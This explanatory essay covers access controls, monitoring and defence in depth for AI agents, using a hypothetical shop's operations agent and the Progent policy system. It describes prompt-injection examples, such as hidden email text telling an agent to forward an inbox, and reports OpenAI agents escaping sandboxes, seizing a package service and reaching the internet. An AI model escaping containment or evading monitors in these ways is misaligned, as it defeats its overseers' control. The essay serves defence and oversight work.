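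In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder considered recording break-ins instead of preventing them. They compared this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can open only by leaving visible damage. They thought the approach suited computers poorly, because a break-in seldom causes physical damage and a clever intruder can erase the records.

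### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The same paper set out the principle of least privilege and gave two reasons for it. The principle limits the damage from an error or an attack, and it leaves fewer programs to check when someone has misused a privilege. If only one of the shop's agents can export customer data, an analyst investigating a leak has only one agent's traces to read.

Some part of the system has to enforce limits on access. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or equipment. Anderson required it to be always running, tamper-proof, and small enough to test completely.

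A SIEM meets at most one of these requirements. Append-only storage can protect its records from tampering, but the SIEM receives only copies of events from connected sources, and actions run without waiting for its approval. It also contains too many rules and format converters for anyone to test completely. A language model that reviews actions before they run comes closer because the actions wait for its decision, but nobody can fully verify a language model either.

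Permission checks can also fall short if they aren't repeated for each request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent that checks its permissions once, at start-up, and reuses the result. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent can still call account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The directorate therefore recommends a central service that decides whether to allow each request as it arrives.

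### Seven controls for the operations agent

The shop could apply the usual controls to its operations agent as follows. The last column shows what the agent could still damage if the shop used each control alone.

| Control | At the shop | What the agent could still damage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Each copy of the agent has its own account | Everything it can damage now |
| Short-lived credential for one task | A ticket about the checkout gives access to the checkout's systems for 30 minutes | The checkout, for 30 minutes |
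| Read-only by default | Any change needs an extra permission | Customers' privacy, because theft only requires reading |
| Isolated execution | Code runs in a container without live data | Live systems, once someone releases faulty code |
| Restricted outbound network | The agent can contact only the payment firm and the cloud provider | Customers' privacy, if it sends the wrong records to a permitted address |
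| Spending and rate limits | 500 customer records per run and $200 of new server capacity a day | 500 customers' privacy per run, $200 a day, or a server it deletes with one call |
| Human approval | An engineer confirms deletions, exports and changes to payment settings | Anything the engineer misjudges or the shop left off the list |

Several of the other controls depend on each copy of the agent having a separate identity, although a separate identity doesn't directly prevent harm. The shop can't give one copy narrower permissions if every copy uses the same key. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing any agent or key that isn't in it.

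Short-lived credentials help most against an outsider who steals one, because it soon stops working. They help much less against a hijacked run that still holds a valid credential. At one action every two seconds, the run can take 900 actions in 30 minutes. In that case, the credential's scope limits the damage. If the checkout ticket gives access to order times but not to names and addresses, none of the 900 actions can copy the customer list.

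The controls are much stronger together. To steal the customer list, a run has to read many records and then send them to someone. With a limit of 500 records per run, an attacker would need to hijack 80 runs to copy all 40,000, and the network restriction blocks the upload to an unfamiliar address.

The shop could also split the agent in two. One agent would read data and diagnose problems but change nothing, and the other would make changes without access to customer data. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this kind of separation, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The first agent could still mislead the second, so the second needs its own limits.

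With all seven controls in place, the operations agent could still release a bad code change that slows the checkout further, enlarge the wrong server, or read a few hundred records it did not need. The shop can recover from most of these, but it could not recover from the theft of its customer list.

### Human approval

Approval requests have an advantage over alerts when nobody is available to respond. If an agent needs approval to delete a server, the server stays in place even if the request goes unread all weekend, whereas an unread alert would leave the agent running. However, legitimate work that needs approval also has to wait until Monday.

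The Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring approval for actions where errors would be damaging or hard to reverse, such as resetting systems, sending outbound network traffic and deleting critical records. It also advises holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent deciding for itself could treat its own mistake as routine.

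Approval offers little protection when reviewers get too many requests. The paid testers in Anthropic's study, for example, stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If the shop's 100,000 monthly runs each made 20 tool calls and every call needed approval, its engineers would get two million requests a month. If only the 2,000 high-stakes runs needed approval, 25 engineers would each review about four a day. But if they did no better than the testers, they would stop only about one of the eight harmful runs among those 2,000.

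Engineers who know the systems and see few requests would probably do better, especially if each request shows the likely effect. "Delete server web-14" is much easier to judge if the request adds "this server handled 3,100 orders today and its last backup is 12 hours old." The approval software should get these facts from the shop's own systems rather than from the agent, because an agent that has misread the server's name will describe the wrong server.

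### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy named another weakness of permission checks. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it stored usage statistics there, and it let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

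The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. The compiler was a "deputy" that acted for the user with its own, greater authority. Hardy argued that users should pass a permission along with the file's name, so that the compiler could not accidentally use its own authority on a file the user named.

An AI agent that reads untrusted text is a confused deputy for much the same reason. It has the shop's authority, but the text directing it may come from a customer. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the agent's failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse". The compiler received the file name in a fixed place, whereas an agent can find something that looks like an instruction anywhere in a complaint, a web page or a tool's result.

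A partial remedy is to allow an action only if the agent, the user and the task all permit it:

allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the actions that appear in both sets. Checking the user's permissions would stop the patching agent from deleting firewall logs for an employee outside the privileged IT group. It would not stop an agent from exporting customer data on the instructions of hidden text in a customer's complaint if the engineer who opened the ticket may export that data herself. To prevent that export, the shop needs the last set, so a person or program has to work out which permissions each ticket requires.

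### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to work out those permissions and ordinary software to enforce them. The software sits between the agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and can restrict its arguments, for example by allowing messages to only one recipient. Rules that forbid an action take priority over rules that allow it, and the software blocks any call that matches no rule.

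The paper's main example is a user who asks an agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice says. At first the rules permit only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The language model then proposes rules that let the agent read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient. If a later email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the attempt fails because no rule allows the agent to send email.

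Hidden text might also mislead the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore compares each new set of rules with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the old policy P allows, and P′ is the new policy, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, checks this for every possible call. Any other change needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink automatically but cannot grow unless the approver agrees.

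The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, some of which contain hidden instructions:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Rules written at the start and never changed | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

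The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it, though slightly fewer with some underlying models. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

Simpler defences did worse on AgentDojo. One removed whole tools that a task did not seem to need, without looking at their arguments. It stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate work. Three detectors trained to recognise hidden instructions had high rates of both false alarms and misses, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences between AgentDojo and the detectors' training data. These results are fairly direct evidence for limiting what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise every attack.

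The 1.0% figure is weak evidence for the guarantee, however, because the software in that test approved every expansion of permissions. The improvement came from the quality of the rules that the language model wrote. The 0% figure depends on the assumption that a reviewer with strong security awareness rejects every suspicious recipient. The main tests also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models resist more attacks without help. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it.

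Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. If each of the shop's 100,000 monthly runs produced three updates, that would still be 18,000 requests a month. At 30 seconds each, they would take 150 hours, as much time as the shop's analyst has for alerts.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hidden instructions could lead Progent's update step to relax its own rules. The paper seems to describe an earlier version of Progent, and the solver's check largely answers this objection as long as the approver is careful. The paper's other criticisms still apply. People make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and Progent does nothing about harmful text in the agent's answers.

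Progent would also be harder to use on the operations agent than on an email assistant. An email tool has a recipient, a subject and a body, and a rule can restrict each one. A shell takes one argument, which may be almost any program. The shop would get more from Progent if it replaced the shell with specific tools, such as "restart server" or "enlarge server", wherever it could.

### How access controls and monitoring help each other

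Narrow permissions make normal behaviour easier to describe. Limiting a run to eight of the agent's 50 kinds of action cuts the possible sequences of two actions from 2,500 to 64. The baseline for some actions drops to zero, so if runs on performance tickets may not read customers' names, a single successful read shows that the policy has failed.

Refused requests are also a useful signal. Suppose 60% of harmful runs and 0.5% of harmless ones ask for something outside their permissions. With 10 harmful runs in 100,000, the shop would get 6 real alerts and 500 false ones, a precision of about 1.2%. That is ten times the precision of the shop's monitor, and an analyst could read all the alerts in about 84 hours a month. The refused action has done no harm, although the run may try something else. The Australian Signals Directorate advises teams to prioritize cases where a safeguard triggered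 or a person denied an action.

These figures depend on narrow and accurate permissions. If a policy omits a permission that ordinary tickets need, harmless refusals will soon greatly outnumber suspicious ones.

Monitoring also improves access controls. A team can compare the permissions an agent holds with those it has used in the past 90 days and remove the rest. Removed permissions should be easy to restore, because one that the agent needs once a year has about a 75% chance of not appearing in a 90-day log. Network logs can also reveal that a restriction isn't working, for example if they show an upload to an address that is not on the permitted list.

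An alert can also reduce an agent's permissions instead of pausing the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatic restrictions when unexpected behaviour appears. Pausing the agent at every alert would lose the shop money. But suppose each alert only closes the agent's outbound access until an engineer confirms the upload, which cuts the cost of a false alert from $200 to $20. If a correct alert still prevents $50,000 of damage, the restriction pays for itself when more than about 0.04% of alerts are real. At the shop, 0.12% are. False alerts would cost about $118,000 a month and correct ones would prevent roughly $350,000 of damage, provided that the restriction always came in time and the harm was theft.

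### Where access controls fall short

No permission system can stop harm that an agent does within its permissions, such as when an agent that is allowed to delete servers deletes the wrong one. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases from Progent's scope. They also removed two AgentDojo tasks in which an attacker steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because the user had asked for a hotel booking. *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a response to the draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same point about agents with a verified identity that stay within their delegated access. It proposes also certifying agents' behaviour, though a certificate would not stop a particular deletion either.

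Open-ended tasks also make it hard to keep permissions narrow. If the cause of a slow checkout could lie in any of four systems, limiting an agent to one of them will probably exclude the system at fault, and avoiding that risk requires broad access to all four.

Policies also contain errors and become outdated. A list of permitted addresses may still include an email provider that the shop stopped using last year. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that incomplete or outdated lists can give agents access to commands beyond their intended privileges. Users can also give an agent too much access by approving an expansion of its permissions that they have not understood.

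The software that enforces the permissions may itself have flaws, as when OpenAI's agents started from a shared credential and took over the package service. Once an agent controls the system that refuses requests, an absence of refusals is no longer evidence that it stayed within its permissions. Alerts about outcomes, such as contact with an outside address, then become the main protection. Enforcement can also be incomplete. Progent can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent's code, but it then misses calls to built-in tools that bypass the proxy, which falls short of Anderson's requirement that the check always run.

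### What official guidance recommends

Three bodies have published guidance that covers these controls for AI agents. The most detailed is from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, published in May 2026. The NIST concept paper is still a draft that mainly asks for advice, and it received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). OWASP, a software security non-profit, instead ranks the risks in a list for agents, which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced in December 2025. OWASP reports that more than 100 experts contributed to the list.

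| Subject | Six national agencies | OWASP | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Give each agent its own identity and keys | Lists identity and privilege abuse among the ten main risks | Asks how to identify and authenticate agents |
| Permissions | Grant the minimum for the task and check every request | Avoid autonomy that a task doesn't need | Asks how least privilege can work for unpredictable actions |
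| Hidden instructions | Filter inputs and validate tools' results | Puts prompt injection first in its list for language-model applications | Asks which controls work |
| Monitoring | Log tool calls, decisions and changes of privilege, and alert on or pause unusual behaviour | Keep agents' behaviour observable | Asks how organisations audit agents |

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's summary of the entry on identity, states that true least privilege is impossible for an agent without its own identity. An article on DEV Community describes OWASP's principle for permissions as "least agency", which goes beyond least privilege. Least privilege would limit what the operations agent can do to the checkout, and least agency would also mean asking whether a fixed script could do the job. In *Shaping the future of AI security*, a guide to the NIST draft, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects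 the responses to influence future compliance requirements.

All three treat prevention and monitoring as complements, but only the six agencies give concrete instructions for most of the seven controls. They recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, isolated environments where agents cannot write to the logs, and rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed this with further advice on oversight, suggesting live monitoring, alerts, logging and a way to halt an agent.

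The agencies also advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the shop's operations agent and many of the IT operations agents that respondents reported in Baron's survey.

### The case for broad access

Agents are useful largely because they can do many things. An agent that can examine only the database will not find the cause of a slow checkout if the fault is in the code. Every missing permission causes a delay while someone grants it, and employees who tire of the delays may lend the agent their own credentials. The agent then has even broader access, and its actions appear in the logs as the employee's.

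Narrow permissions can be expensive. Suppose 5% of the shop's 100,000 monthly runs need a permission nobody foresaw, and each delay takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $80 an hour. These delays would cost about $133,000 a month. If the shop's 10 harmful runs each cause $50,000 of damage, narrow permissions have to prevent at least 27% of that damage to be worthwhile. They probably would, because they block bulk theft and most deletions. A team whose agents work only on disposable test data could reasonably decide against them.

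But an agent can have a broad job without having broad permissions in every run. It could first look for the cause of the slow checkout with read access to all four systems, but not to customers' names. Once it found the cause, it would request permission for one change, such as enlarging a particular server. The engineer would approve a specific action with the diagnosis in front of her, which is much easier than working out in advance what "sort out the checkout problem" should allow.

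## How layers of defence combine, and when they fail together

An engineer who approves one specific change can still misread it, and a list of permissions can still contain a mistake. Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that the failure of one does not mean the failure of all. OpenAI's *strengthening cyber resilience* describes a typical set of access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outbound traffic and monitoring, along with systems for detection and response. At the online shop, the operations agent's safeguards belong to four stages:

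| Stage | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Narrow permissions, short-lived credentials, outbound network limits, an engineer's approval |
| Detection | SIEM rules, baselines, a reviewing model, tripwires |
| Containment | Pausing the run, revoking its tokens, blocking its network access |
| Recovery | Backups, delayed deletion, replacing stolen keys |

Few of these safeguards help against any given harm. If the agent deletes a live server in a single call, detection and containment come too late, so the shop has only prevention and recovery. If the agent uploads the customer list, recovery can do almost nothing. The shop therefore has to count its safeguards separately for each harm.

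Detection and containment also form one layer, because neither limits the damage without the other. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and staff stop 90% of those in time, together they stop 81% and miss 19%. With an added permission check that misses 10%, 1.9% of harmful runs get through (10% × 19%). Treating these as three separate layers that each miss 10% would give an estimate of only 0.1%.

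### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose that every attack on the operations agent has to get past three complete layers, each of which misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that pass all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. With 10 attacks a month, one would succeed about every eight years.

Now suppose that a single weakness, such as a stolen administrator's password, defeats all three layers at once in 5% of attacks. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so a test of any one layer would give the same result as before. If q is a layer's miss rate in the other 95% of attacks, then

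0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053

and the share of attacks that pass all three layers is

0.05 + 0.95q³ ≈ 0.0501

About 5% of attacks would then get past all three layers, fifty times more than if the layers were independent, and one attack would succeed every two months. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference, but one without it would cut the figure to 0.5% if it missed 10% of attacks, and to 2.5% even if it missed half of them. A mediocre safeguard can therefore be worth more than a good one if it fails for different reasons than the existing layers.

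Layers can fail together even if they share no parts, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee analysed the same problem in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to do the same job. They showed that if some inputs are harder than others, the programs will tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose each of the shop's layers misses 5% of ordinary attacks and 55% of subtle ones, and one attack in ten is subtle. Each layer again misses 10% on average, but the share that passes all three is

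0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017

or 17 times the figure for independent layers.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Each version was reliable on its own, but at least two failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than independence would predict. *Great Models Think Alike* found that language models' mistakes overlap too. A baseline, a reviewing model and a tired engineer may all miss a wrong deletion because it looks routine.

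### What an agent's safeguards tend to share

Five shared causes are especially likely with AI agents:

| Shared part | What can fail with it | How to separate it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential | Permission limits, attribution and the power to stop one run | Give each copy its own credential, and keep the accounts for logs and backups apart | Issuing and renewing more credentials |
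| One network gateway | The outbound limits, the network log and the emergency block | Add a second filter at the cloud provider, under a different administrator | Two lists of permitted addresses to maintain |
| One logging platform | Every rule, baseline and reviewer that uses its records | Send a few critical alerts straight from their source to a pager | Duplicate alerts and extra storage |
| One model as agent and reviewer | The choice of action and the judgement of it | Use an unrelated model, and fixed rules for the worst actions | A second provider and more tests |
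| One on-call team | Triage, approval and the decision to stop | Name a deputy in another team, and let software pause runs | Wages and some wrongful pauses |

The layers differ greatly in cost. Separate credentials are fairly cheap once the shop has a system to issue them. A second reviewing model is affordable if it reads only the 2,000 high-stakes runs a month. At the 14,600 tokens a run that Zhang, Yang and Xu measured, that is 29 million tokens, compared with about 1.5 billion for all 100,000 runs. People cost far more, because staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. A small company will therefore probably rely on an automatic pause instead of a second night shift.

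One component may also belong to several layers without anyone planning it. In the July 2026 incident, the agents used OpenAI's package service to get approved software, to exchange messages and to get around the network restriction. A team can look for such components by listing the safeguards against one harm and tracing each to the accounts, machines, software and people it depends on. Anything that every safeguard depends on could cause them all to fail together.

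Separation has limits, however. Two gateways may run the same software and have the same flaw. Each new safeguard also needs maintenance, and people may check less carefully if they expect another layer to catch their mistakes. For example, an engineer who sees that a reviewing model has already passed a request may approve it without reading it. The shop could reduce this risk by hiding the model's verdict until she has decided.

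### OpenAI's independence principle

OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from the July incident. In its August 2026 technical report, it calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" across prevention, detection and mitigation, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. Overlapping controls also need to be independent. For example, two network filters that check the same traffic are not independent if one administrator account controls both.

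The planned changes apply this principle to OpenAI's research systems. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the code separate from the real one. Its network access is isolated separately at the sandbox and at the wider cluster of machines. Other controls keep an agent's workload from changing its own network limits, and OpenAI is isolating or replacing shared services that could offer a less protected way out. To improve detection, OpenAI is adding host sensors, tripwires and automated probes that regularly check whether the controls work. It is also building a tool that can stop evaluations by workload, agent or task.

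Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these changes took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research. In August, many Astra workloads were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

In September, soon after the new arrangement began, a model in training reached the internet. The network restriction and the automatic shutdown both failed, but the monitor and the manual stop still worked. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

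OpenAI also had its strongest models attack its own containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These weaknesses in three kinds of boundary are a reason not to assume that several layers will hold just because each looks strong.

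The balance between layers changes when a model is deployed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). In deployment, where models have broader access, alignment and system-level controls matter more. The shop's operations agent needs access to live systems to do its job, so isolation offers less protection and the remaining layers have to be stronger.

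Little independent evidence shows whether OpenAI's new layers of defence work, since Wijk and colleagues did not assess them. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings and help identify improvements. Their work supports OpenAI's account of the incident but does not measure how often one attack could defeat several of the new controls.

### The safety-case proposal

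Requiring a developer to write down why it believes its safeguards are sufficient can expose weaknesses that the safeguards share. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

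OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

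The proposed argument covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises what each would require:

- For alignment training, developers would check their data for tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit the test environment.
- For containment, they would attack their own sandboxes and every service that a model could reach during training.
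- For monitoring, they would watch runs live, keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, and use alerts that page a person and automatically pause the run.

OpenAI advises developers not to give automated graders access to a model's written reasoning, which protects the independence of these layers. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out while behaving just as badly. The training would then appear to have worked, and the monitor would lose much of its evidence at the same time.

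The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to a company that deploys an agent in its own systems. Such a company could still borrow the format by writing down, for each serious harm, which layers should stop it, the evidence that each layer works, and what the layers have in common.

The proposal has also received little outside assessment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which is commentary rather than an audit, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls the proposal a good aspirational list that would be far better than current practice. But he does not think that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. This would help a team test whether its layers are independent, because it could check whether the others would have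 caught the blocked attempt.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. As described in December, the proposal does not say who would enforce this, and outsiders cannot verify the capability figures OpenAI has published. The company wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well developers can monitor their models, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. If so, a safety case based on last year's detection rate needs new tests for each new model.

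### Choosing a control for each action

The shop does not have the resources to apply every layer to every action, so it should reserve the strictest controls for damage it could not undo. It should block actions that could do serious harm and that no legitimate task needs. If a task does need such an action, the shop should require approval when it could not stop or reverse the harm in time. If the harm would be serious but reversible, it can allow the action with live monitoring and a quick way to pause the run. It can allow and log everything else, and read those logs only in spot checks or investigations.

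| Action | Plausible damage | Can the shop undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase backups | Permanent loss of data | No | Block |
| Delete a live server | An outage and lost orders | Only in part | Require approval |
| Switch off the fraud check | Goods shipped to thieves | The setting, but not the shipments | Require approval |
| Release new checkout code | A slow or broken checkout | Yes, within minutes | Allow and watch |
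| Read page-loading times | Almost none | Nothing to undo | Allow and log |

The fraud check shows why a team has to consider an action's consequences as well as the action itself. Anyone can switch the check back on in a second, but the shop cannot recall the parcels it sent while it was off.

A rough calculation can help with borderline cases. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, s the share of harmful requests that the approver stops, D the damage the shop could not undo, and c the cost of one approval. Approval is worthwhile when

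p × s × D > c

Suppose an engineer spends three minutes reviewing each request at $80 an hour, which costs $4, and stops half of the harmful ones. If one request in 250 is harmful, approval pays for itself when a harmful request would cause more than $2,000 in lasting damage. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the damage would have to exceed $80,000.

Better recovery lowers D, so it can replace some approvals. If a standby server could take over within seconds and had a copy of every recent order, the shop might let the agent delete servers under live monitoring instead of requiring approval. The choice of safeguard should also depend on the circumstances. Making a shared folder public is harmless if the folder contains product photographs, but should require approval if it contains customers' addresses.

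### Testing the layers together

To learn whether layers fail together, a team has to test them all on the same harmful events, rather than test each layer separately, and record which events each one misses. In live use, the permission check would block most of these events before the monitor had anything to detect. In a test environment, the team can avoid this by having each layer record its decision without enforcing it.

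Suppose the team plants 200 harmful events, and the permission check and the monitor each miss 20. If the failures were independent, about two events would get past both layers. If 12 get past both, the joint miss rate is 6% rather than 1%, and the team should find out what those 12 have in common. For example, they may all involve a tool whose arguments nobody records.

Tests with planted events can reveal a large common cause of failure fairly quickly. If the cause defeats every layer in 5% of attacks, and the tests are typical of real attacks, 50 tests have a 92% chance of including at least one such failure. Showing that joint failures are rare takes many more tests. Even if at least one layer catches the planted event in each of the 50 tests, the true joint miss rate could still be about 6%. The team would need about 3,000 tests without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the rate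 is below 0.1%.

An exercise should test the shutdown as well as the alert. At 18:00 on a Friday, the team could start a run in a copy of the shop's systems that reads invented customer records and uploads them to a test address. The team stops the clock only when the model, its scripts and its sub-agents are inactive and its tokens no longer work, and then restores the systems from a backup. It should repeat the exercise with the SIEM switched off, and again with the on-call analyst told not to answer, to test whether the other layers work when one fails.

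Coverage and delay are both useful to measure. Coverage includes the share of agents whose logs arrive and the share of high-stakes actions that have at least two layers with no credential, platform or approver in common. Measures of delay should include the slowest cases as well as the typical one, because if nine exercises end within 10 minutes and the tenth takes all weekend, the median is still 10 minutes or less.

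### Why a quiet dashboard is not evidence of safety

A dashboard may show no alerts because no agent has done harm. It may also show none because the logs have stopped arriving, the alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads, or the monitor does not recognise the harm or does not cover every agent. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring left out some agents before the July incident.

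An absence of alarms can even be a sign of failure. The shop's monitor raises about 5,900 false alarms a month, or roughly eight an hour. If they arrive at random and at a steady rate, the chance of an hour without any is less than 1 in 3,000. An hour without alarms is therefore much more likely to be due to a broken connection than to unusually good behaviour.

A monitor with several stages can also lose real cases. OpenAI's monitor starts with probes that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model and then an investigating agent. Each stage mainly examines what the previous one flagged. If each stage kept 90% of the real cases it received, only 73% would get through all three. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI therefore sends a random 5% of the activity that the first stage doesn't flag for further review. It also reports that OpenAI's frontier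 reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewing model.

The shop could sample its unflagged runs in the same way, but when harm is rare, planting test events is quicker. It could run a harmless test every hour that should trigger an alert, and page someone if no alert appears. This checks the connection from the log to the analyst, but only for a signal that the monitor already recognises. To test for subtler harm, the team would also have to plant events such as a run that copies 25 invented customer records an hour.
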